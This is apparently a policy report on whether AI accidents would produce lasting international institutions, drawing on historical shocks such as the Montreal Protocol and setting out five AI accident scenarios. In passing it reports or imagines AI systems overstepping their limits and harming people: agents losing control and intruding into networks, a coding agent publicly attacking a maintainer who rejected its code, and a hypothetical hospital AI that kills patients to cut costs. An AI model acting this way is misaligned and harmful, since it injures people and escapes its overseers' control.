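| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Yes | Russia denied it | No | Rival drafts | Against limits | No new binding limits | Fails on obligations |
| COVID-19, 2020 | About 15 million dead in two years | Yes | Origin disputed | Yes | Only for influenza | Divided over vaccines | Over 5 years, unfinished | Main treaty not in force |
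| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Little damage | Slight | Partly disputed | Advisory panel only | No | For warnings, US against global rules | 10 weeks | Too early |

### Severity matters less than expected

The number of deaths a shock causes has almost no visible connection with whether it produces lasting institutions. The Cuban missile crisis, the Torrey Canyon and the Rhine fire killed hardly anyone, and each led to arrangements that still work. COVID-19 killed more people than all the other peacetime shocks combined, and governments still cannot sign the main treaty that came out of it.

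Severity probably matters more than this comparison suggests, because it helps determine which events governments notice. The table includes only shocks that alarmed several governments and omits thousands of smaller accidents that did not. Similarly, height tells you little about which professional basketball players score most, although short people rarely become professionals. Among accidents bad enough to alarm several governments, the more severe ones don't seem much more likely to produce a lasting institution.

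### What the lasting arrangements had in common

No arrangement passed the tests against the wishes of the states that created the risk. This is nearly true by definition, since one of the tests requires those states to take part. It helps with prediction only if outsiders can judge a government's interests before it decides. Sometimes they can, as in 2011, when anyone could have counted America's old reactors and guessed how the US government would view paying to refit them. But when Khrushchev refused a test ban in August 1962, few people could have predicted that he would accept a very similar one a year later.

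The harm also crossed a border, or threatened to, in every case with a lasting result. When harm stayed within one country, as at Three Mile Island and Bhopal, governments could rely on their own laws. Cross-border harm is not enough by itself to produce a lasting result, as NotPetya and COVID-19 show.

Governments also agreed on the cause in every case that produced a lasting result, though there is less reason to think this agreement is necessary. They may need to agree on only part of what happened. The World Health Organization's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement without settling where the virus came from, because they knew how it spread.

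An existing organisation and a ready proposal mostly save time, which can decide the outcome when attention is brief. Governments had both after Chernobyl and needed five months, compared with 21 months just to sign a text after the Titanic, when they had neither. But the hotline needed no organisation, existing agencies could not secure binding rules after Fukushima or Ebola, and the Baruch Plan failed even though it was detailed.

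The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, compared a smaller set of cases and listed five conditions for an international agreement: existing institutions, clear attribution, harm across borders, aligned political interests and available solutions. The list is sensible, but when the wars, the hotline and the failures are added, aligned political interests and cross-border harm seem to separate the successes from the failures better than existing institutions or available solutions do.

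### Duties to warn and limits on what states may build

Governments agreed on the hotline in eight months, on notifying each other of nuclear accidents in five months, and on reporting new diseases in two years. Limits on what states or companies may build came much later, if at all. The superpowers took almost ten years after the Cuban missile crisis to freeze the number of their missile launchers. The main rules on tanker design took effect sixteen years after the Torrey Canyon oil spill. No treaty sets binding worldwide limits on cyber weapons, and the Swiss proposal on reactor design failed.

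The difference comes largely from who pays and when. Until an accident happens, a duty to warn requires a government to maintain only a contact point and a few staff, and each government expects to receive warnings in return. A limit costs particular companies or ministries money as soon as it takes effect. They know this in advance and can lobby before the vote, while the benefit is spread thinly and consists of accidents that never happen.

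Rivalry also makes limits harder to accept. They are easier to accept when they burden all competitors and cheating is easy to see. A shipowner who pays for a double hull, for example, loses little if competitors must pay too and port inspectors can check. But a state that gives up a weapon may lose a war if its rival secretly keeps one.

The 1963 test ban imposed a limit quickly, but it still allowed underground testing, so neither superpower had to stop developing weapons. Duties to warn can also hurt the countries that comply, and some have lost flights and trade after reporting an outbreak. Assistance demands little of states only while it remains optional, which helps explain why they find it so much harder to agree on a fixed share of vaccine production.

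### Testing the list on the ozone layer

Sixteen cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions. If each condition were either present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, most of which don't appear among the cases. The conditions also overlap, since standing bodies write proposals and harm across borders gives governments common interests. The cases are not independent either, because the guidelines that followed Three Mile Island became the basis for the treaties after Chernobyl. A case that wasn't used to draw up the list of conditions is a somewhat fairer check.

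Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable, nontoxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. Ozone protects people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. The United States and a few other countries restricted CFC sprays in the late 1970s, but concern then faded.

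In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, 28 countries agreed under it to share information and monitor ozone-depleting chemicals. The convention did not limit CFCs, but the conference let the UN Environment Programme start talks on a protocol that might. In May, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s, a loss that became known as the "ozone hole". On September 16, 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998.

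In May 1985, the factors on the list were mixed. The danger crossed borders, a standing body existed and talks were already authorised. But governments did not agree on the cause, and the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed controls. Someone using the list would have predicted more monitoring and a long delay before any limits, but governments agreed on limits within 28 months.

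#### How much the hole influenced the negotiators

In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), who was the chief American negotiator, recalls that during the talks most scientists considered the ozone hole an anomaly. It did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Firm evidence that CFCs were responsible came only in March 1988, six months after the treaty was signed. Benedick therefore describes the treaty as preventive action based on theory rather than observed harm.

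*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) calls the ozone hole "a political trigger" even if it was not a scientific one. It notes that a "hole" frightened people in a way a declining trend never could. In spring 1986 American environmental groups demanded immediate cuts, and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency said society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. Staff at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, came to believe that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

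Both accounts can be right. Nobody could yet explain the ozone hole, so it gave negotiators no basis for choosing a target, but it made American regulation more likely, which gave companies a reason to prefer an international rule. The hole had less effect on the timetable, because governments at Vienna had already agreed to aim for a protocol in 1987. Benedick's account deserves some caution, since it credits the negotiators with foresight and supports an argument for acting on climate change before all the evidence is in. The hole probably had its largest direct effect after the signing, when the 1988 findings gave governments good reason to tighten the treaty.

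#### Substitutes and the companies that made them

The Montreal Protocol is commonly explained by the fact that industry already had substitutes. The Option Space, for instance, writes that DuPont had developed profitable alternatives by then. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, tested this explanation by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes and comparing them with those for industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone.

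Patents and articles on the substitutes were few before 1987, and their numbers were flat. Afterwards, patents rose by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent relative to the comparison group. A second method, which builds a closer match from a weighted mix of comparison chemicals, gave smaller increases of about 135 per cent for patents and 180 per cent for articles. Patents rose gradually after the signing, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions until the treaty created a market. If they had, patents should have jumped immediately.

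This is good evidence that the main research came after the treaty, but weaker evidence that the treaty alone caused it. The proof against CFCs arrived only six months after the treaty and also gave companies reason to expect tighter rules.

DuPont did have a head start on substitutes. It spent about $70 million on them in the late 1970s and revived the programme in 1986, according to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. It had stopped the funding in between because customers would not pay more for substitutes while CFCs were available. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected the new chemicals to cost five to ten times as much as the most common CFCs and to earn better margins. Only governments could create a market at those prices. Buyers could bear the increase fairly easily, since CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. In September 1986, DuPont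 and an American coalition of about 500 producers and users accepted international controls.

European producers resisted longer. The French company Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the talks, and Benedick says American diplomats once found an official European negotiating instruction on Atochem's letterhead. The final terms made refusal less attractive. Members would restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and could later ban products made with CFCs. Developing countries got extra time to comply, which NIWA (2025), a New Zealand research institute, considers critical to the treaty's wide acceptance. Britain, a leading opponent, also gave up the European Community's presidency, and countries that favoured controls took over the Community's side of the negotiations.

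Dugoua argues that the modest first target made later ones possible. Because it was binding, companies invested in substitutes, which lowered the expected cost of further cuts. Governments agreed on a complete ban in amendments of 1990 and 1992. Falkner adds that companies' choices shaped these later negotiations. DuPont and Atochem expanded production of transitional substitutes that still damaged ozone somewhat, while Britain's ICI moved faster to chlorine-free chemicals. Most European governments then wanted tougher limits on the transitional substitutes than the United States did.

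The Montreal Protocol passes all five tests. Every UN member has joined it, its secretariat and fund still operate, and countries have phased out about 98 per cent of the substances it controls, compared with 1990 levels. Governments adopted it before there was agreement on what caused the ozone hole, so such agreement can't be necessary, although it later helped them strengthen the treaty. The case also shows that initial opposition to a limit can change during negotiations, particularly if the first limit is affordable, countries outside the treaty lose trade and some powerful companies expect to gain. Under those conditions, governments can agree on a limit early.

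### Which theories survived

Kingdon's prediction that a disaster achieves little without a ready proposal held up best. Officials designed no large regime entirely after the shock. The rules on pollution from ships come fairly close, because governments wrote much of the text after the Torrey Canyon oil spill.

Birkland's early work implied that visible, concentrated damage brings the most change, but this does not hold between states. Bhopal's victims were far more visible than the loss of ozone above Antarctica, yet the ozone loss brought more international change. Birkland's later view, that organised groups use a disaster to get what they already wanted, fits DuPont's behaviour well and also fits the American and Russian opposition after Fukushima.

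Downs was right that governments mostly keep what they build during an alarm, but less right that they rarely build anything later, as the International Atomic Energy Agency shows. The Montreal Protocol also departs from his cycle, in which support falls as people learn the true cost of a solution. After 1987, companies learned that replacing CFCs cost less than many had feared.

SARS and the tanker accidents of 1976–77 each revived a stalled text, which fits Baumgartner and Jones's claim that pressure for change builds up until something releases it. Their claim that institutions with less friction change more gradually fits the Montreal Protocol. Its members can tighten existing limits by a vote that binds them all, without a new round of ratifications, and they have done so repeatedly in small steps.

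### Expected dates instead of crises

Manulak (2022), in *Change in Global Environmental Politics*, argues that governments reform institutions when they all expect each other to be ready at the same moment, often an anniversary. Preparing for serious negotiations takes a lot of work. Officials must study the options, get instructions from their cabinet and win over legislators, and this effort is wasted if other governments have not done the same. Manulak compares this to hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them take part. A prominent date makes each government more confident that the others will be ready.

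More than a third of the UN's global environmental treaties date from two short bursts, in the early 1970s and early 1990s. The second burst surrounded the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. No sudden shock preceded the summit, so Manulak attributes its timing to the twentieth anniversary of an earlier conference in Stockholm. A tenth-anniversary conference in 1982 also had a date to focus on, but it achieved little because the leading states saw no need for reform. In 1987 a UN commission proposed reforms that most governments liked, but without such a date they put off the main changes for five years.

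This explanation is compatible with crises mattering, since Manulak counts them, including the discovery of the ozone hole, among the events that can bring governments' expectations together. It also accounts for the role of scheduled dates, which the list of conditions leaves out. The Montreal Protocol had its target year before the ozone hole became public, and the diplomatic responses to the OpenAI incident clustered in a week when leaders were already meeting. But governments choose when to hold conferences, and may hold them when they already want reform. Dates, like disasters, can also look more significant after an agreement than they did before.

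### Whoever explains the crisis best

The political scientists Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell see a crisis as a contest between explanations, in which officials, opponents and interest groups argue about how serious the event was, who was to blame and what should change. The winners use the crisis to protect themselves or advance their policies. In *From Crisis to Reform?*, Boin and 't Hart (2022) argue that efforts to make one interpretation dominant affect the chances of reform, and they warn against too much optimism about change after crises.

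The ozone talks included a contest over framing. Late in the talks, opponents of controls in the Reagan administration suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. According to Benedick, the ridicule that followed helped lead to President Reagan's personal decision to support strong limits. Framing may also help explain why many people remember COVID-19 more as a failure of governments than as a reason to give an international body more power.

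A persuasive explanation of an accident has less effect when the people who accept it would have to pay for the changes, as with refitting old reactors after Fukushima. An international agreement also needs support in several countries, each of which will have its own debate about the accident. An explanation that persuades Washington by blaming China, for example, would probably make agreement with Beijing harder.

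## How different AI accidents would probably play out

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether a survivable accident would help their cause. Those who think it would help argue that ministers rarely spend money or anger an industry because of a forecast, and that warnings about losing control of AI have mostly been forecasts. After an accident, legislators could respond to something that had already happened, and each would know that the others had seen it too. A group with a bill or treaty text could then ask for a decision while everyone was paying attention.

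In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) argues from history that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". Chesterman's examples include the League of Nations, the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), though the IAEA is a weak example because no accident prompted it. Chesterman also thinks governments react inconsistently. After Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety, several countries founded safety institutes, but the 2025 summit had dropped "safety" from its name, and many attendees thought it resembled a trade show.

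### Why the same accident can teach opposite lessons

*The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) argues that an event warns only people who already know what it would mean. Elmore had already thought about what a machine that could hold a conversation would imply, and so reacted strongly to ChatGPT and soon founded the campaign group PauseAI US. Most people hadn't thought about this, so they were surprised for a while and then got used to ChatGPT.

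Elmore imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and lawyers suggest whatever explanation protects their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest or made up its mind.

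In the discussion below Elmore's essay, a reader quotes the essayist Gwern, who argues that calling a near miss a warning shot is already an interpretation. One person may see a narrow escape where another sees that nothing bad happened and feels reassured. Stefan Torges is more hopeful in the same discussion. He replies that ChatGPT did set off a burst of policymaking, though not much of it lasted, and that using such moments well takes a lot of groundwork.

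Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doubt that a clear warning will ever come. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they argue that an AI capable of taking over would not make a clumsy attempt and fail, so any accident people survive will involve a weaker system, and its developer can blame the accident on that weakness. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping make a pathogen, for example, companies could reply that a smarter model would have seen through the trick, and that the world now needs better AI to defend against pandemics.

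They also point to research that makes viruses more dangerous. Nobody has ruled out that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and they think even a small chance that it did should have been enough to stop the riskiest experiments. As of August 2025, most of that research was continuing.

The sceptics are probably right that the lessons of an accident aren't obvious. Their argument is less convincing if it means that accidents with less capable systems teach nothing about later ones. If ordinary training methods lead a weak system to deceive its operators, people have learned something about those methods. The two camps also give much the same practical advice. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, in the way that the September 11 attacks led to the invasion of Iraq because some American officials already wanted that war.

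### A race that fear does not slow

A different reason for doubt comes from game theory. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals who are close to deploying an extremely powerful AI. The first to deploy is the leader and pays a cost *I*. The AI turns out safe with probability π, in which case it is worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S* and the leader gets the rest. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

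leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

A rival that expects the other to deploy will go first if leading gives it a higher payoff than following. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison. The rival therefore goes first if *V* exceeds I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π), whatever the value of *D*.

Suppose *V* is 80, *I* is 40, *D* is 200, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. The table shows how the payoffs change when one of these numbers changes.

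| Case | Leader | Follower | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | −16 | −40 | Lead |
| An accident doubles *D* to 400 | −56 | −80 | Lead |
| An accident lowers the chance of safety to 40 per cent | −128 | −120 | Follow |
| The follower keeps a fifth of the value | −28.8 | −27.2 | Follow |

In the first case, both rivals expect to lose, but each expects to lose less by leading. Doubling the harm from a catastrophe leaves that difference at 24. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values at which rivals deploy despite expecting a loss. With these numbers, the region runs from 50 to 100 before the accident and from 50 to 150 after it, so a more frightening catastrophe makes the region larger.

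An accident could even speed up the race. If each rival thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and the other's only 60 per cent, the advantage of leading rises from 64 at the starting values to 104 when *D* doubles. Officials in the United States or China might well reason this way after an accident in the other country.

The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. Tan's discussion of warning shots is mainly about *D*, but an accident also changes people's view of how likely AI is to fail. In the third row of the table, that change is enough to make following the better choice, but the effect fades as the prize, *V*, grows. If *V* were 4,000, the chance of safety would have to fall below 1 per cent before a rival preferred to follow. The fourth row shows that the results also depend on the follower getting almost nothing, yet developers a few months behind the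 leader have so far kept their customers.

The table also omits the case where neither rival deploys, in which both get zero. That is better than −16, but a rival will wait only if it trusts the other to wait. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the RAND Corporation modelled the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. An accident that raised *D* would then favour restraint, but Tan replies that this race has already begun. Monitoring could calm its early stages, but a rival that saw the other about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

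Governments can also change the payoffs. Tan proposes penalties for unsafe deployment and a treaty that shares the gains. With the model's starting values, a penalty of 400 or a guaranteed one-third share for the follower would delay deployment until it benefited the two rivals together. Tan concedes that no company or state could put up a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, though a smaller one would still help. Tan also accepts that a warning shot could work if it was severe enough to bring in such measures. The model gives good reason to doubt that fear alone would slow anyone down, but it does not address the political question of whether an accident would lead to rules.

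### Five accidents

The percentages in the table below are judgements based on the conditions that separated lasting arrangements from short-lived attention. They assume that the accident happens in the next few years, with today's level of preparation. A "lasting duty to warn" means that the United States and China agree to tell each other about serious AI accidents and still do so ten years later, with or without a standing body. A "durable institution" must pass all five tests.

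| Accident | When outsiders would know the cause | Most likely response | Least likely response | Lasting duty to warn | Durable institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained loss of control | Days to months | Voluntary commitments and lawsuits | Limits on training | 25% | 5% |
| Failure of power or finance in several countries | Months | Reporting rules for AI in essential services | Limits on training | 40% | 20% |
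| Biological attack aided by AI | Months, or never | Controls on DNA orders and some models | Limits on general AI capability | 30% | 15% |
| Accident in a secret or military programme | Years, except through spying | Silence or a private explanation | Inspections | 30% | 5% |
| Run of small incidents | Gradually | National reporting laws and product fixes | A new treaty | 20% | 10% |

Without another accident, the chance might be about 20 per cent for the duty to warn and 5 per cent for the institution, because Washington and Beijing have already promised to set up a channel. The accidents in the first and fourth rows therefore add little or nothing to the chance of an institution.

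Lasting limits on how powerful AI may become are unlikely in every row, with a probability probably below 5 per cent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, already contains annotated treaty language for such limits. But a proposal needs a sponsor able to put it forward, and no major government has adopted this one.

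#### A contained loss of control

OpenAI's agents caused an accident of this kind in July 2026, and another would probably get a similar reaction. The developer would know first. Other governments would hear from the developer, or from a victim that had noticed an intruder. Most governments would blame the developer's security.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applies them to ten cases. A developer's loss of control is supposed to trigger a response at once, even if nobody gets hurt. In one case, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The incident was graded only as an alert, the middle grade. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on, so it was unclear which developer, if any,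 had lost control.

Diplomats could turn criteria like these into a draft notification rule within months, but no government has sponsored one. The UN's scientific panel cannot draft rules, and in mid-November the United States and China were still developing their alert channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

The chance of a durable institution is low because ministers would have little damage to explain to voters, as after Three Mile Island. It would be higher if the agents had entered a Chinese government network, because American officials would then urgently need to convince Beijing that they had not ordered the intrusion.

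#### A failure of power or finance in several countries

Everyone would notice a blackout or a banking failure within minutes, but finding the cause would take much longer. On May 6, 2010, American share prices briefly fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Regulators took nearly five months to publish their main report on this "flash crash", and in 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader with contributing to it. Investigating an accident involving AI agents from several companies reacting to each other would be at least as hard.

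A clear cause would not guarantee a treaty either. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. The company admitted its mistake the same day. Governments adopted no international rule, probably because most services recovered within days. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) refers to this outage in discussing risks to energy, transport, finance and communications, and criticizes the lack of an international mechanism that governments could quickly activate to respond together.

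An AI failure would therefore have to last longer or kill people, for example by cutting off heating in winter. Victims would blame the power company or bank, the supplier of the AI, and the regulator that approved it. If the supplier were American and most of the victims were not, liability could become as contentious as it was after Bhopal.

Financial regulators would have a head start over electricity regulators, who have no worldwide body comparable to the Financial Stability Board. The board's members include the United States and China, and in 2025 it published a common format for reporting operational failures. Negotiators could also copy European Union rules, which Gomez and colleagues describe as setting measurable thresholds for reporting computer failures at financial firms, such as 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, or effects in two member states.

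This accident has the best odds because of these advantages and because neither Washington nor Beijing gains from a market collapse. Rivals would also learn very little about how to build better AI systems from a report that one had failed in a bank. The resulting rules would probably require banks and grid operators to keep manual controls and avoid depending on a single supplier, while developers kept training more capable systems. If either government suspected sabotage, the odds would fall by perhaps half, because negotiators would face the same denials as after NotPetya.

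#### A biological attack aided by AI

An epidemic that someone started with AI's help would at first look like any other. Laboratories might find signs within weeks that the pathogen was engineered, but AI's role could remain unknown. A careful attacker could spread questions over several accounts or use a downloaded model, whose developer would have no record of the conversation.

Gomez and colleagues tested the eight criteria on a case in which Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The criteria call for an immediate response when AI helps with a biological or chemical weapon, but the first criterion is whether AI was a cause at all. Nobody had confirmed that it was, so the case required no international response.

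Most people would blame the attacker first, then perhaps the company that sold the DNA or the developer of the model. The World Health Organization (WHO) could coordinate the medical response, though without the United States as a member. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have provided them.

Narrower proposals are closer to ready. Some DNA suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, and governments could make this compulsory. They could also ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, as Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council. All the leading powers want to keep such weapons away from terrorists, just as the nuclear powers wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. This shared interest is the main reason the chance of an institution is as high as 15 per cent.

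But during the epidemic, governments would be competing for vaccines and paying for AI to help design them. The attack would therefore quite likely become a reason to build better AI faster, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear. This could happen alongside sensible controls on DNA.

#### An accident in a secret or military programme

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth and accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but could not prove it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Russia, the United States and Britain then agreed to visit each other's biological sites, but the visits stopped within a few years.

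A military AI accident could easily follow the same course. The programme's staff would know at once, rival intelligence agencies might learn part of it, and the public might hear nothing for a decade. If the accident damaged something abroad, the victim would probably suspect an attack. Civilian bodies could do little. The UN's panel deals only with non-military uses of AI, and Gomez and colleagues follow existing laws in excluding military systems, so the second step of their test ruled out a case about AI that reportedly chose targets for the Israeli army.

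The estimates assume that the other government finds out, because nothing would follow otherwise. Two frightened governments could then agree fairly quickly on how to warn each other, as the superpowers did after the Cuban missile crisis. They could start from the planned memorandum on crisis communications between the American and Chinese militaries. Neither military would let foreign inspectors examine its most secret systems, so the chance of a durable institution is no higher than it would be without the accident.

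#### A run of small incidents

Some harms never produce a single shock, and Gomez and colleagues cite two examples. The chatbot Grok's image generator was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people an hour at its peak. OpenAI has reported that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Almost none of this would count as serious if each image or conversation were judged separately.

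If AI accidents became frequent, people would blame each developer for its own product and gradually get used to the news. This fits Birkland's suspicion that events stop focusing attention once they become frequent. Courts and national regulators would handle most of the response.

Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a cause and judging them together. For ongoing harms, they suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud all the time and raise the alarm when losses exceed an agreed level. This would need common definitions and years of comparable data, which AI companies do not yet have.

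A slow accumulation of small failures has some advantages. It gives officials time to draft agreements and avoids an urgent quarrel over a single disaster. Small failures are also easier to admit than large ones. The 10 per cent chance of an institution mostly reflects the possibility that a technical reporting system grows this way, as the nuclear one did, perhaps helped by a scheduled conference.

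### Responses that would do harm

The quickest harmful response would be for companies to hide more hazards. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers can see most AI hazards first but have the least reason to report them. A large lawsuit or criminal charge after an accident would make every other company more reluctant to report. Aviation partly avoids this problem by separating safety investigations from questions of blame. But victims have a fair claim to compensation, and a company that never pays for accidents has less reason to prevent them.

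A government might also take over its leading AI companies. This could improve security and stop a reckless firm, but it would probably bring secrecy and turn a commercial race into a military one. In August 1946, while diplomats were still discussing the Baruch Plan, President Truman signed a law that put American atomic energy under government control and restricted the sharing of information about it. The law ended most cooperation with Britain, which had helped build the first bombs. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

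An accident can speed up a race by revealing how powerful a system is, as the bombing of Hiroshima revealed the atomic bomb's power to Stalin. In Tan's model, an accident can also speed up a race by making each rival more convinced that only it can be trusted to go first. This risk is greatest when the accident happens in the rival's country, because officials can then blame the rival's carelessness without asking whether their own laboratories use the same methods.

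Governments can also aim rules at the wrong danger. After a biological attack, for example, they might restrict models that anyone can download and leave companies free to use much stronger ones internally. Those restrictions could be a reasonable response to the attack but do nothing about loss of control. They might even increase that risk if politicians then thought they had dealt with AI.

### What preparation would change

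*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing accidents and include very little about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Officials would have some of the most important conversations for the first time during a crisis.

The most useful thing to prepare is probably a short notification text listing events that a government must report even if no harm resulted. Gomez and colleagues suggest three: AI help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control. WHO's rules similarly require governments to report even a single case of smallpox. The July attack on Hugging Face would have counted as a loss of control, although it fell below the thresholds in American state laws. A treaty would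 also have to require each government to collect reports from its own companies.

Governments also need a common scale for the severity of AI accidents. Police and road safety agencies in the United States grade crashes from property damage to death. AI has no such scale, so *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) had to weight self-driving car accidents by analysts' ratings of their effect on national security, which is a poor measure of injury.

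*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a five-level scale that could serve as a draft. The top level requires more than a million deaths, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, or financial losses of more than $100 billion. COVID-19 would qualify, but NotPetya, which caused $10 billion of damage, would not. The scale still needs work, because Gomez and colleagues found that an incident could score 3 in several categories and still have no way to reach 4.

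An agreed threshold would also help governments act together. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to prevent a climate catastrophe. When they were unsure where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

Joint investigation is harder to arrange. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with Apollo 1, the spacecraft in which three astronauts died in a fire in 1967. Engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and could trace the fire's probable cause to damaged wiring. Nobody can yet trace an AI's behaviour that way. But investigators could keep the exact model and its logs and run the model again under the same conditions, which they can't do with a reactor. That might establish what the system did and how often it would do it again, which may be enough for governments. The developer's country would have to agree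 to preserve this evidence and let foreign experts see the results, ideally without giving them the model.

Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specified accidents, including what would make them act and what they would do. A public authority would look for gaps and run exercises. Companies may resist because detailed plans limit their freedom, and may file plans they don't intend to follow, so Mengesha would make some of them put down a deposit that they would lose if they failed to act. A national registry is plausible. American and Chinese companies are unlikely to share their full plans, but the two governments could rehearse their response to one hypothetical accident.

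If the draft text, the scale and the rules for preserving evidence were all in place before an AI accident disrupted power or financial systems, the chance of a lasting duty to warn might rise from 40 per cent to about 60 per cent. These preparations would help much less in securing limits on AI development, because drafting is not the main obstacle there.

### Data centres compared with ports

Port inspectors made the shipping conventions work, and several writers hope that controls on computing power could do the same for AI rules. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips, housed in buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity. Only a few companies can make the best chips. Chesterman notes that although private firms decide what to build and when to release it, states still control markets, infrastructure and strategic inputs.

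*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats inspections of nuclear plants and chemical weapons as its strongest precedents. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that countries could punish serious violations by imposing export controls and cutting off access to shared computing. Like detaining a ship, these penalties would cost the violator money until it complied.

However, an inspector would learn less in a data centre than in a port, where a tanker's hull is visible. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that inspectors in a nuclear plant can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material, but they have no equivalent way to measure what an AI can do. They could count chips and record how much power they used, but they would still need the operator's cooperation to find out what the chips were computing. A company can also copy a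 trained model to another country in hours. Better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given level of ability, so a threshold based on chips would need frequent revision.

Like the IAEA, an AI inspectorate could start small, by checking where the largest groups of chips are. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA's first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its inspections became far more intrusive later.

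A more basic difference is that a data centre stays in one country, where the government inspecting it may want its own companies to win. Port inspection works because ships have to visit other countries, whose officials have no reason to protect the owners. Chip sales offer a partial substitute for port visits, since data centre owners must keep buying new chips, but China is developing its own and already regards American export controls as a weapon against it.

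Restricting access to markets comes closer to the shipping model. In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation modelled partly on the aviation and shipping agencies. It would certify countries whose rules met its standards, and members would restrict trade in AI products and chips with uncertified countries. A company that wanted foreign customers would have a reason to press its own government to comply. That incentive would not apply to a system that a company or an army kept for its own use.
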